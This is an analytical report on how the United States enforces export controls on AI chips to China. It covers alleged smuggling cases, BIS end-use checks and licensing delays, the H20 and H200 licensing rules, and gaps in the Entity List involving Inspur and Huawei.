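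Lui owned EarthMade Computer, a reseller near Los Angeles. Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 he bought restricted servers, named false end users and sent the machines to China through Malaysia and Singapore. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports, citing the indictment, that two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. Shipping companies seldom buy AI servers for themselves, and a similar mismatch helped prosecutors in the ALX Solutions case. The 27 servers went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur, and a co-conspirator later told a Malaysian official that they had gone on to a buyer in China.

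### Operation Gatekeeper and Megaspeed

The smugglers in Operation Gatekeeper, which prosecutors in Houston announced in December 2025, started inside the United States. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had already pleaded guilty that October. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, according to *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas). More than $50 million in wire transfers from China funded the scheme.

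Prosecutors charged two other businessmen, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. Gong's associates allegedly bought chips through people who claimed to be supplying customers in the United States or in countries that needed no license. Workers in American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and the shipping papers described the goods as generic computer parts. Yuan allegedly recruited inspectors for a Hong Kong logistics company and agreed to tell them not to mention China. After officers detained a shipment, he allegedly discussed what story might get it released. The government seized more than $50 million worth of chips in the operation.

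The evidence about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that split from a Chinese gaming business in 2023, comes mostly from the press. In October 2025 the *New York Times* reported that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's products and that the Commerce Department was investigating whether it was helping Chinese companies evade the controls. Singapore's police said they were investigating it too. Nvidia said it had visited Megaspeed's sites and found no sign of diversion. Chinese customers could lawfully rent computing power from such a company at the time, so Chinese users in its data centers would not have proved a violation, and missing chips would have been much better evidence of one.

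| Case | Amount | Admitted in court | Only charged or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | $2.5 billion bought by Company-1 | Sun's part in the conspiracies | The roles of Liaw and Chang |
| Lui | More than $300 million | Nothing | All the allegations |
| Gatekeeper | At least $160 million | Smuggling by Hsu and Hao Global | The December 2025 charges against Gong and Yuan |
| Megaspeed | About $2 billion bought | Nothing | Investigations in two countries; Nvidia disputes any diversion |

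Smugglers use more than one transit country. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes another case, in which three people allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company and send them to China through Thailand.

### How many chips got through

Epoch AI's range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025 measures computing power, so it counts one B200 as more than two H100s. Earlier estimates cover shorter periods. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. It relied largely on press reports about smuggling deals and sellers. The *Financial Times* used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to estimate that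 at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025.

The court cases offer a rough test of these figures. The Supermicro, Lui and Gatekeeper cases involve about $2.96 billion of hardware, or some 84,000 chips at the price Lui allegedly paid. An estimate of the total then depends on what share of the smuggling these three cases represent:

Total smuggled = chips in known cases ÷ share of smuggling that became known

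The three cases would make up 29 percent of the total under Epoch AI's low estimate of 290,000, 13 percent under its median of 660,000, and about 5 percent under its high estimate of 1.6 million. All three shares are believable, and no one has a good way to choose between them.

The calculation may also overstate the computing power that reached China, because it assumes that everything Company-1 bought went there. But it treats every chip as an H100, so it would understate the total if any were B200s. These errors may not cancel out. The cases can't rule out even the top of Epoch AI's range, but if most of the allegations are true, the bottom of its range for 2024 looks too low.

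### Eighteen hundred visits a year

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its annual report. Only 54 were pre-license checks, and the other 1,786 took place after shipment. The agency handled about 30,500 license applications in calendar 2025, or roughly 565 for every pre-license check. These figures cover all goods that BIS controls, and BIS does not publish how many of the checks concerned AI chips.

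Export control officers stationed abroad carried out about 88 percent of the checks. Senate investigators counted 11 officers in 2024. If there were still 11, each would have completed almost 150 checks in the year, or about three a week, including travel and reports. In 2023 the Center for a New American Security reported that a single officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. BIS has since said it is greatly expanding its enforcement staff.

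A region with one officer clearly needs more people, but BIS could still have sent someone to Company-1 first. A company that bought $2.5 billion worth of AI servers in two years would rank near the top of any list of the region's customers. The alleged $510 million surge happened about seven months before the December 2025 visit. BIS may have lacked the data or the reason to go earlier, since the buyer needed no license. The inspector general's audit of Russia checks also found that specialists chose shipments by hand without assessing risk.

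An earlier visit might have kept later servers out of China even if it recovered none of those already shipped. A supplier that knows its customer's machines are missing has to stop selling to that customer or risk prosecutors using that knowledge against it. Post-shipment checks are therefore more useful when a customer buys in many installments, as Company-1 did, than when a smuggler makes one purchase and disappears.

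### China's say over visits

American officers have no right to enter a company's premises in China. Under a 2004 understanding between the two governments, China's commerce ministry arranges each visit and its officials go along. The ministry can therefore delay a check, and the company knows in advance that visitors are coming. BIS cannot make the ministry move faster, but it can penalize Chinese companies for delays.

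In October 2022 BIS set a timetable for cases in which a foreign government's inaction kept officers from checking a company. After 60 days, BIS would put the company on its Unverified List, which makes buying American goods harder. After another 60 days, it could move the company to the Entity List. China also kept strict pandemic restrictions until that December. The number of checks for China and Hong Kong then nearly quadrupled, according to figures in the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026).

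| Fiscal year | All exports to China and Hong Kong | Verifications | Exports per verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 18,638 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 24,607 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 32,636 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 8,013 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 10,266 |

The threat of listing and the end of the pandemic restrictions came too close together to separate their effects in the table. Whatever the cause of the increase in visits, the number of exports did not fall by a comparable amount. In 1998 inspectors saw one of the 191 fast computers that American companies had sent to China. By 2023 the Chinese government was allowing well over a hundred visits a year.

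The ratio for fiscal 2024 is striking:

174 ÷ 1,786,369 = 0.0097 percent, or about one verification for every 10,300 exports

The comparison is also easy to misuse because the auditors' export total came from customs data on all exports to China and Hong Kong, including farm goods and other products that BIS has no reason to inspect. If only one export in a hundred had been of concern, the same 174 checks would have covered about 1 percent of them. The auditors did not report a count of controlled exports, so the true share is unknown. The figures also leave out servers that left the United States for Taiwan or Southeast Asia and reached China later, the kind of export at issue in the Supermicro case.

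### Ninety-nine unfinished checks

The inspector general's main complaint was about how BIS handled visits after approving them. Auditors examined all 642 verifications that the agency approved for China and Hong Kong between fiscal 2020 and 2024 and found 99 still open in its case system, some after several years. Officers had never carried out 23 of the 99, which involved goods worth about $1.75 million. The public version of the audit omits descriptions of the goods at BIS's request.

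The other 76 were mostly visits that officers had made but specialists in the United States had not closed. The specialists are supposed to pass a favorable result to a supervisor within 10 days and an unfavorable or inconclusive one within five. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year, and eight for at least two. In 13 cases, the delay had kept BIS from putting a company with an unfavorable or inconclusive result on its internal watch list. In five, specialists had not opened the investigative lead that the rules required.

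The effect on any one shipment is probably small, since 23 missed visits is under 4 percent of the total. The delays matter more for the next sale, because BIS's reviewers can't act on an unread result. Managers learned of the 99 cases only from the auditors. The case system can't send reminders, so supervisors had to open each record to see whether it was overdue.

The auditors recommended regular monitoring of each check from approval to closure, and reports to the head of export enforcement. BIS accepted both recommendations but disputed the finding that it had not taken adequate action to enforce the controls, arguing that visits are only one part of its work. The objection has some merit, because the auditors did not examine BIS's investigations, seizures or fines. But the agency could have found these 99 files without more officers in Beijing, and neither the number of chips nor China's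 commerce ministry was responsible for the results going unread.

### Can inspectors simply count the racks?

In June 2025 David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, argued that smuggling was much less of a danger than critics claimed. He said that people imagined chips in a briefcase, but the product was a server rack eight feet tall that weighed two tons. He said officials could easily check for missing racks by going to the data center and counting them.

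The size of a rack does little to prevent smuggling. The alleged Supermicro shipments were individual servers, which a forklift or a few people can move, and freight companies carry heavier goods every day. The Gatekeeper smugglers dealt in the chips themselves, which are small enough to relabel and ship as computer parts. Sacks's description does fit Nvidia's newest rack-scale machines, which are awkward to move and useless without special power and cooling, but a buyer can still ship one to a data center in China that has both.

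Counting is the better half of the argument. Thousands of servers often sit in one data center, so an officer can cover many of them in a day and doesn't need to test every one. If a share *f* of the servers are dummies and the officer switches on *n* servers chosen at random, the chance of missing the fraud is:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ

If half the servers at a site are dummies, testing 10 at random would miss the fraud about once in a thousand visits. If one in ten is a dummy, testing 29 brings the chance of missing it below 5 percent. These sample sizes are nearly the same for a site with a thousand servers as for one with fifty thousand. In the warehouse that prosecutors describe, one server that failed to start might have exposed the fraud.

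The test only works if the servers can run. If a warehouse lacks a suitable power supply, an officer would have to open some machines and examine the chips, or refuse to count any server still in its box. BIS could reasonably treat a customer with thousands of uninstalled AI servers as unverified until the servers are running somewhere. This would inconvenience honest buyers whose data centers are behind schedule, which is common, but the burden would be small compared with the value of the servers.

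Passing an end-use check shows only what was on site that day. The buyer can move the servers the next week, and a dishonest buyer could borrow real machines for the visit. IAEA inspectors address this by returning regularly and leaving seals and cameras, while a BIS officer usually visits once. Software that reports a chip's location could reduce the need for repeat visits, if the buyer can't disable it.

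American officers in Southeast Asia also depend on local governments to let them in and to stop goods at the port. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export or transship American AI chips, under the catch-all clause of its 2010 export-control law. Its customs officers can now hold a server bound for China even if the buyer has broken no other Malaysian rule.

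## Nvidia's H20 and H200 for China: the licensing workload

In January 2026, BIS opened a legal route for exporting Nvidia's H200 to China. The H200 was one of the chips that the Gatekeeper smugglers had dealt in. Because exporters must apply to BIS for a license, a large market should strain licensing less than it strains other tools. Yet BIS processed about a fifth fewer applications in 2025 than in 2023 and took much longer on each one.

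### The H20: unlicensed, blocked, then licensed

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the limits of the October 2023 chip rule. Its TPP is 2,368, below the 2,400 limit for a chip of its density, so Nvidia sold it in China without a license through 2024. But TPP does not measure memory speed, which matters a great deal for running a trained model. The H20 reads its memory at 4,000 gigabytes per second, faster than the H100.

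On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or data-exchange speed. Officials sent the company a private notice, so they did not have to rewrite the control list first. Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion. BIS lists the restriction among its achievements for 2025 and faults the Biden administration for leaving the chip uncontrolled.

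The block lasted about three months. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump to lift it, arguing that it helped Chinese competitors. In July the administration said it would grant licenses, and in August BIS began issuing them after Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. The chip stayed the same, so neither the number of goods nor a shortage of inspectors can explain the two policy changes.

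By then the Chinese government had turned against the H20. That August, regulators steered state-backed buyers away from it, and many canceled their contracts, Tom's Hardware reported. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from about $4.6 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter ending in October.

### Nine certifications for an H200

Trump announced on December 8, 2025, that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China in return for a 25 percent surcharge, as Albergotti (2025) reported in *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*. The BIS rule that followed, effective January 15, 2026, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips already on sale in the United States with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800. The limits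 seem to fit AMD's rival MI325X more closely, at about 20,900 and 6,000. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed both limits.

The H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20, according to *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*, from MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China. The H200's total processing performance (TPP) is 6.7 times the H20's.

The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same chips for its data center in Malaysia, BIS still applies a presumption of denial to the export license. Because the H200 is made in Taiwan, Nvidia has to bring each chip to the United States before sending it to China, so that a laboratory can test it and the government can collect its 25 percent as an import tariff.

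BIS requires nine certifications from each applicant. The table groups them by subject.

| Condition | Who supplies the evidence | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and memory below the limits | Exporter | An independent American laboratory, before every shipment |
| No delay to American orders and no loss of factory capacity for American customers | Exporter, with supply data | BIS |
| China's total no more than 50 percent of what American customers have received | Exporter, from its shipping records | BIS |
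| No military, weapons or Entity List buyer or user | Exporter | BIS and the reviewing agencies, with their own intelligence |
| Screening of customers who use the chips remotely | Chinese buyer, through the exporter | BIS and the reviewing agencies, mostly on paper |
| List of remote users in China and seven other places | Chinese buyer, through the exporter | BIS and the reviewing agencies, mostly on paper |
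| Physical security of the site | Exporter, in a written description | BIS, by visiting |

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial interest in the sale. It may test a sample it picks from each batch. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time for any reason.

The laboratory test is the strictest check in the rule, but it covers the fact least in doubt, since Nvidia has little reason to misstate the speed of its own chips. The facts about the buyer are riskier, and for these the exporter passes on what the buyer has told it. BIS promises to confirm the certifications routinely by "any methods it deems appropriate", so BIS decides how much to check.

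A cloud company that buys the chips must list the customers in China who will rent them. It must also not let those customers pass the weights (the numbers that make up a model) of models trained on the chips to anyone BIS has not been told about or approved. Alibaba and Tencent serve cloud customers across China, so their lists would be long and soon out of date.

The rule's introduction states the 50 percent cap in units, while the binding text states it in TPP. For the H200 alone, both give the same limit because every H200 has the same TPP. If American customers have received a million H200s, China can receive half a million, and the limit rises with American sales. Nvidia knows these totals, but a distributor that applies for its own license would have to get them from Nvidia.

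### What BIS approved and what arrived

BIS keeps applications confidential, so the public figures come mainly from unnamed officials and congressional testimony by Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the agency. Those figures cover approvals, and nobody has published the number of H200 applications refused.

| Date in 2026 | Approved | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| May | About 10 buyers, up to 75,000 chips each | None |
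| July | About 10 buyers | "Very few" |
| August | Up to 100,000 chips each for ByteDance and Tencent | First small deliveries to both |
| November | About two dozen firms that buy or handle the chips | About 600,000 waiting in Hong Kong |

The May figures come from a Reuters report. The buyers included Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. They could buy from Nvidia or through approved distributors such as Lenovo and Foxconn (TrendForce, 2026). On July 14, Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that shipments had been "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

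Beijing, rather than BIS, held up most deliveries. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China began approving H200 imports case by case in August, and that each buyer had to keep most of its US-approved quota outside the mainland. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

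American export law has treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so BIS considers these chips already exported to China. Kessler's "very few" in July included Hong Kong, which means the stockpile built up in under four months. If the report is right, the 50 percent cap implies that American customers have received at least 1.2 million H200s. That is plausible, because Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of that generation outside China by October 2025. Only Nvidia's sales records could confirm it.

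The H200 matches the H100 in peak speed, so the Hong Kong stockpile holds almost as much computing power as years of smuggling had brought into China by the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. Unless the stockpile is moved elsewhere, licensed trade will add about that much to China's computing power as soon as Beijing lets the chips in.

### The empty office in Beijing

In November 2026 several news sites reported that the United States had licensed a Chinese company whose office was empty. The story came from a *New York Times* investigation of November 7 by Ana Swanson, Kalley Huang and Keith Bradsher, which a Turkish newspaper republished the next day as *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi* (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher 2026). According to the republished version, reporters went to the registered address of the company, New Matrix, and found an unfinished shell in an industrial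 park on the northwestern edge of Beijing, with wires hanging where the lights should have been. The building's directory did not list the company.

New Matrix was 17 months old. According to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, Chinese corporate records connect two of its main owners to companies associated with Wise Road, a private equity firm that the Commerce Department added to the Entity List in 2024. Two analysts told the *Times* that New Matrix might be a front for firms linked to Wise Road. *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」*, by the Taiwanese journalist 彭 (2026), notes that this is the analysts' inference and no government has confirmed it. In September, the *Times* had found that a second approved company, Maginfra, had an apparently unused office.

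An empty registered address is weak evidence by itself, since a company can register in one place and work in another. But New Matrix did not answer the reporters' questions, and a company that assembles servers needs a workshop somewhere. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* describes both companies as approved buyers, but according to the original report, New Matrix had permission to build the chips into servers. The difference matters because an assembler passes the chips on, and the rule requires a description of security and customer screening at the "ultimate consignee", the final recipient. An assembler's own premises may therefore receive less scrutiny.

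The number of goods doesn't excuse BIS in this case, because it had approved only about two dozen companies. Visiting each one before licensing would have required fewer than half as many visits as the 54 pre-license visits BIS made worldwide in fiscal 2025. China's commerce ministry would have had to arrange the visits, but BIS could have withheld each license until the visit took place. Liza Tobin, a former White House official for China, told the *Times* she doubted that either the Commerce Department or Nvidia was doing enough to make sure buyers followed their license terms. A BIS spokesman replied that the agency carefully reviews every application for national security risks.

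### One license, 75,000 chips

A license names the parties, the item and the largest quantity the exporter may ship, and the exporter can usually draw on it over several years. BIS expected the H200 rule to bring in only about 100 more applications a year, or 0.3 percent of the 30,500 it processed in 2025. Yet ten licenses of the size reported in May would cover:

10 × 75,000 = 750,000 chips, or about 94,000 eight-chip servers

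At $25,000 a chip, each license would cover chips worth nearly $1.9 billion, but BIS counts it as one application in its statistics, the same as a license for a single oscilloscope.

Reviewing a large license may not take much longer than reviewing a small one, because the buyer's identity and ownership need the same checks for 75 chips as for 75,000. The extra work comes after shipment, when someone has to confirm that 9,375 servers per license are where the buyer said they would be and find out who is renting them. One application also covered the six coolant pumps for Sanmen, but anyone could see whether they were installed. The number of items to check can therefore rise even when the number of applications falls.

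The reverse also holds, since many applications concern goods that pose little risk. Neither the number of licenses nor their dollar value is a good measure of the work. BIS would also need to publish quantities and remote users, at least as totals across all buyers.

### Longer waits, more cases in the queue

BIS processed 24,782 license applications in 2013 and 37,943 in 2023, a rise of 53 percent, according to GAO. In July 2026 the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter to Kessler from Senator Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, which gives an average wait of 38 days in 2023 and 62 days in 2025. The number of cases open at any one time is roughly the number processed per day multiplied by the average wait:

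2023: 37,943 ÷ 365 × 38 ≈ 3,950 open cases

2025: 30,500 ÷ 365 × 62 ≈ 5,180 open cases

So the average wait grew by almost a third while BIS finished a fifth fewer cases. The true wait may be longer, because the average includes only finished cases and leaves out, for example, an application that BIS has held for 200 days without a decision.

Warren's letter cites press reports that BIS holds some routine applications indefinitely, despite the 90-day limit, and that American companies have lost business while waiting. Those reports rely largely on unnamed sources. They are compatible with an average processing time of 62 days, which would result if nine in ten applications took 40 days and the rest took 260.

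### BIS's defense

In its annual report, BIS argues that 62 days is well within the 90-day limit and about the same as the 60-day average in 2024, despite a 43-day government shutdown. The comparison with 2024 answers much of Warren's criticism, because 22 of the 24 days added to the wait between 2023 and 2025 came in 2024, before the current leadership took office. Warren's letter compares only 2023 and 2025.

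However, the 2024 figure comes from officials who benefit if that year looks slow. In her letter, Warren asks BIS for the 2024 annual report, which would let outsiders check the figure.

BIS also says its staff answered 35,516 inquiries from exporters in fiscal 2025, about 4,750 more than the year before, and that licensing officers help companies directly with their applications. But much of its defense concerns enforcement. Civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and indictments rose from 112 to 162. One settlement, with the chip-design software company Cadence, accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties. Large fines may deter exporters from breaking the rules, but they don't shorten an honest company's wait for a license or show whether BIS examined an H200 buyer properly.

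### Staff and money

BIS's total funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, a 52 percent increase after inflation. Its funded positions rose from 403 to 585, but 104 of the 182 new posts went to an office that protects American communications and technology supply chains, including by keeping Chinese software out of cars. The enforcement side grew from 171 posts to 247, while the side that reviews license applications and writes the rules grew from 217 to 218.

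| Year | Applications processed | Posts on the licensing side | Applications per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 24,782 | 217 | 114 |
| 2023 | 37,943 | About 218 | 174 |

The number of posts given for 2023 is the fiscal 2024 figure, since the number fluctuated in between. At the end of fiscal 2024, 52 of BIS's 585 posts were vacant.

GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan. Its last one dated from 2016, and BIS stopped mentioning it in budget requests after fiscal 2017. BIS told the auditors that it had used a staffing model in 2024 to work out how many people it needed, but did not include the model in the material it gave them. Congress has therefore had to judge requests for more staff without seeing the calculation behind them. The Commerce Department accepted GAO's recommendation to write a long-term plan.

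For fiscal 2025 BIS asked for about $223 million, but Congress did not pass a new spending bill for the agency, and its budget stayed at roughly $191 million. For fiscal 2026 the administration asked for about $300 million, and Congress granted about $235 million in January 2026, a 23 percent increase. BIS says it hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026. The new officers may help with visits and investigations, but the 2013–2024 figures suggest that new money tends to go to enforcement while the licensing side stays the same size.

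Staff losses are harder to measure. Warren wrote in her letter that the Commerce Department had lost roughly 20 percent of its staff, but that figure covers the whole department, including the Census Bureau and the weather service. She asked how many people had left BIS since January 2025 and how many it had replaced. No public figure covers licensing officers alone, and their experience may matter more than their number.

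### Volume, departures, the shutdown or policy

The number of applications explains part of the strain. Licensing staff handled about 50 percent more applications per post in 2023 than in 2013, which left little room to absorb a shock. But the number of applications has fallen since 2023, so it can't explain the longer waits since then in any simple way.

That count includes only the applications BIS finished, so it doesn't show how many applications companies filed. If exporters filed fewer in 2025, those applications should have moved faster. If they filed as many as in 2023, about 7,400 would have been left over for 2026, and the lower count would reflect the delay. Warren asked BIS for both numbers, which would help show whether filings fell or processing slowed.

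Staff losses could account for most of the fall in output. If the licensing side had lost a fifth of its 218 posts and the remaining staff had kept up the 2023 pace, it would have finished about 30,300 applications, very close to the actual figure. The shutdown could also explain much of the fall. It lasted 43 days, or 12 percent of a year, and adding those days back at the same pace would give about 34,600 applications, making up more than half of the fall. The two can't both have had their full effect, or output would have fallen further than it did.

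The shutdown's effect on the average wait was probably smaller. Suppose all review had stopped for 43 days. Each of about 5,200 open cases would have waited 43 days longer, and each of about 3,600 cases filed during the shutdown would have waited half that long on average:

(5,200 × 43 + 3,600 × 21.5) ÷ 30,500 ≈ 10 days

BIS says review slowed during the shutdown but does not say it stopped, and some of the delayed cases finished only in 2026, so 10 days is a generous estimate of the shutdown's effect on the 2025 average. Without the shutdown, that average would probably have been between 52 and 62 days, well above the 2023 average of 38 days.

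Most of the increase therefore dates from 2024, so the shutdown and departures of 2025 cannot have caused it. Changes in procedure fit the timing better. In 2023 BIS agreed to stop deleting license conditions that it thought broke its guidance and to refer such disagreements to the interagency committees instead. BIS told GAO that these referrals lengthen processing. Reviewers at other agencies also sometimes recommended denial just to start a dispute, because a dispute let them see all of BIS's information about a buyer. Few of them could open the classified website that held some of the relevant reports. BIS had also frozen most firearms licenses from October 2023 until the following spring, which probably added some very long waits to the 2024 average.

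Policy choices probably kept licensing waits long in 2025. Warren's letter cites trade-press reports of licensing pauses during a policy review early that year, and reports that Kessler delays applications by reading large numbers of documents himself. BIS has not published figures showing how many days this adds.

The H200 applications seem to have been treated the opposite way. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, which cites three people with knowledge of the matter, Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales to China faster. He sometimes did so over the objections of other agencies, according to Stanciuc's (2026) summary of the report, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*. If these accounts are accurate, BIS could move quickly when its leadership wanted it to, even with the same licensing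 staff and queue. It did so for chips that had faced a presumption of denial until January, while exporters of ordinary goods waited.

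## Huawei, Inspur and the Affiliates Rule: listing companies that can re-form

New Matrix, the H200 assembler with suspected links to a company on the Entity List, was not on any list itself. For most of the list's history, an entry has covered only the company BIS names, not its subsidiaries, former managers or business partners. The California arm of Inspur, a Chinese server maker, has exported billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers since BIS listed its parent in 2023. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, obtained TSMC-made chips years after it was listed.

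### How a company gets onto the list

To add a party to the Entity List, the committee of officials that controls the list needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the party threatens American security or foreign policy interests, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) document *Additions to the Entity List* (2025). That is a much lower standard than a criminal court applies, and the company gets no hearing beforehand. A majority of the committee can add a company, but removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote. BIS estimates that a request for removal takes 15 hours to prepare.

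A typical entry requires a license for every item under American export law, including ordinary goods that other buyers in the same country can get without one. The requirement applies whenever the listed company is a party to the deal, even if it is not the final user. Some entries also cover foreign-made goods produced with American technology, so a chip made in Taiwan can need an American license. Each entry also states how BIS will review applications, with a presumption of denial for some companies and a flat policy of denial for others.

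Sellers that ignore the list can face large penalties. Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-making equipment, paid $252 million in 2026 for exports to a listed company, according to BIS. Evertiq's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei* (2026) reports that the German manufacturer sold sensors and software to Huawei and its affiliates for four years. Both sellers were large companies with records that investigators could demand and assets they could reach. Small resellers are harder to punish, and listed buyers still find supplies. BIS listed the supercomputing center in Jinan in 2021, but the center was still obtaining Nvidia products in November 2026, according to Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026).

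### One program or thousands of buyers

One state organization usually directs all of a nuclear weapons program's purchases. Once officials identify a front company, they know whom it is buying for and can refuse all its orders. This blocks little legitimate trade, because the front has no other business. The program can register a new front within weeks, but an unfamiliar buyer stands out in such a small market.

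Thousands of real Chinese companies and institutions, including cloud providers, car makers, universities and start-ups, have ordinary reasons to want the same AI chip. Listing one has no effect on the others, and any of them could buy a few extra servers and resell them. A listing can also disrupt a great deal of normal business. In October 2025 BIS listed Chinese units of Arrow Electronics, an American distributor, over parts found in drones. It let the company resume normal business ten days after Arrow took action, according to Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025).

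Real companies can also re-form and keep their skills. In 2019 BIS listed Sugon, a Chinese maker of supercomputers, because military users had its machines. Managers from Sugon then founded Nettrix, which became one of China's largest AI server makers and worked with Nvidia, Intel and Microsoft, The Decoder reported. BIS listed Nettrix in March 2025, almost six years after Sugon. Unlike a front company, whose main asset is a name that nobody suspects, Nettrix had engineers who knew how to build servers and whom suppliers were glad to deal with.

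### Inspur: two years between the group and its subsidiaries

BIS listed Inspur Group on March 2, 2023, for acquiring American goods to support China's military modernization. Inspur was the world's third-largest server maker, and its subsidiary on the Shenzhen stock exchange had sales of nearly $10 billion in 2021, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US tech firms grapple with latest curbs on China's Inspur* (2023). BIS named the group but none of its subsidiaries. Gibson Dunn's *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls* explains the "legally distinct" standard that BIS followed at the time. A listing covered the named company and its branches, but a subsidiary with its own legal identity could keep buying until BIS listed it too.

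A few days after the listing, the Taipei Times (2023) reported that Nvidia and Cisco could still supply Inspur's affiliates without asking permission. Inspur directly owned shares in about 30 firms, some of which had dozens of units of their own. Its joint venture with Cisco sat under three layers of companies. People familiar with the matter said officials were working on the problem and might need several weeks.

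In March 2025, two years after listing Inspur Group, BIS listed six of its subsidiaries, including the one traded on the Shenzhen exchange, for helping to develop supercomputers for military use. The number of subsidiaries doesn't explain the delay, because BIS had listed 68 Huawei affiliates together with their parent in May 2019 and more than 80 others by August 2020. Anyone could look up Inspur's direct holdings in a commercial database. Either BIS had not identified the subsidiaries before it listed the group, or officials chose not to list them.

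No public count exists of the chips that American companies sold to the Chinese subsidiaries in those two years. Reuters, in Fidelity's *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units*, could not determine whether the sales had continued. The Shenzhen subsidiary's revenue rose about 74 percent in 2024, so listing its parent did not cripple it. But that revenue included servers with Chinese chips or with Nvidia chips that needed no license.

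The March 2025 entries also show why even a listed name can be hard to screen. The entry for the Shenzhen subsidiary has eight aliases and 19 addresses. Three of the addresses are in Jinan, at No. 1036 Inspur Road, No. 1036 Wave Road and No. 1036 Langchao Road. They are probably the same place, since Inspur's Chinese name is Langchao, which means "wave".

### Aivres, the subsidiary that BIS left out

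Trade through Inspur's American unit is much better documented. After the 2023 listing, the California-based unit renamed itself Aivres but kept its offices and workforce, according to IANS's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech* (2026), which summarizes a *New York Times* investigation. The parent's interim report of August 2023 used the new name, but its annual report of April 2024 no longer mentioned the company. By November 2025 Inspur reportedly held only 33 percent of Aivres.

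According to Asia Times, the *Times* found in shipping records that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion worth of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. That is more than twice what Company-1 bought in the Supermicro case. More than $3 billion of it was computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba, ended up using the servers. One buyer, Megaspeed, got most of its $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips through Inspur's American subsidiary, according to World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*.

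Much of this trade was probably legal. When Nvidia sells to a company in California, the sale is domestic and needs no export license. The export takes place only when Aivres ships the servers to Malaysia, and whether that shipment needs a license depends on the buyer there, not on who owns Aivres. The law behind the Entity List also authorizes a list of "foreign persons", which makes it awkward to list a California corporation. Some of the servers allegedly went on to China, which would have required a license, but the *Times* findings mainly concern servers outside China that Chinese companies used remotely.

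### A TSMC chip inside a Huawei processor

In 2020 BIS extended its restrictions on Huawei to chips that foreign factories make for the company with American technology, and TSMC stopped supplying it. In 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor and found a TSMC-made die (the piece of silicon that holds the circuits). Evertiq reported that TSMC then informed the American and Taiwanese governments.

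The die matched one TSMC had made for Xiamen Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer connected to the cryptocurrency hardware company Bitmain. Clarke's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* reports that TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo, which said it had never done business with Huawei directly or indirectly. Sophgo was not on any list and designed its own chips. It had no known ownership link to Huawei, so checking names or shareholders would have found nothing.

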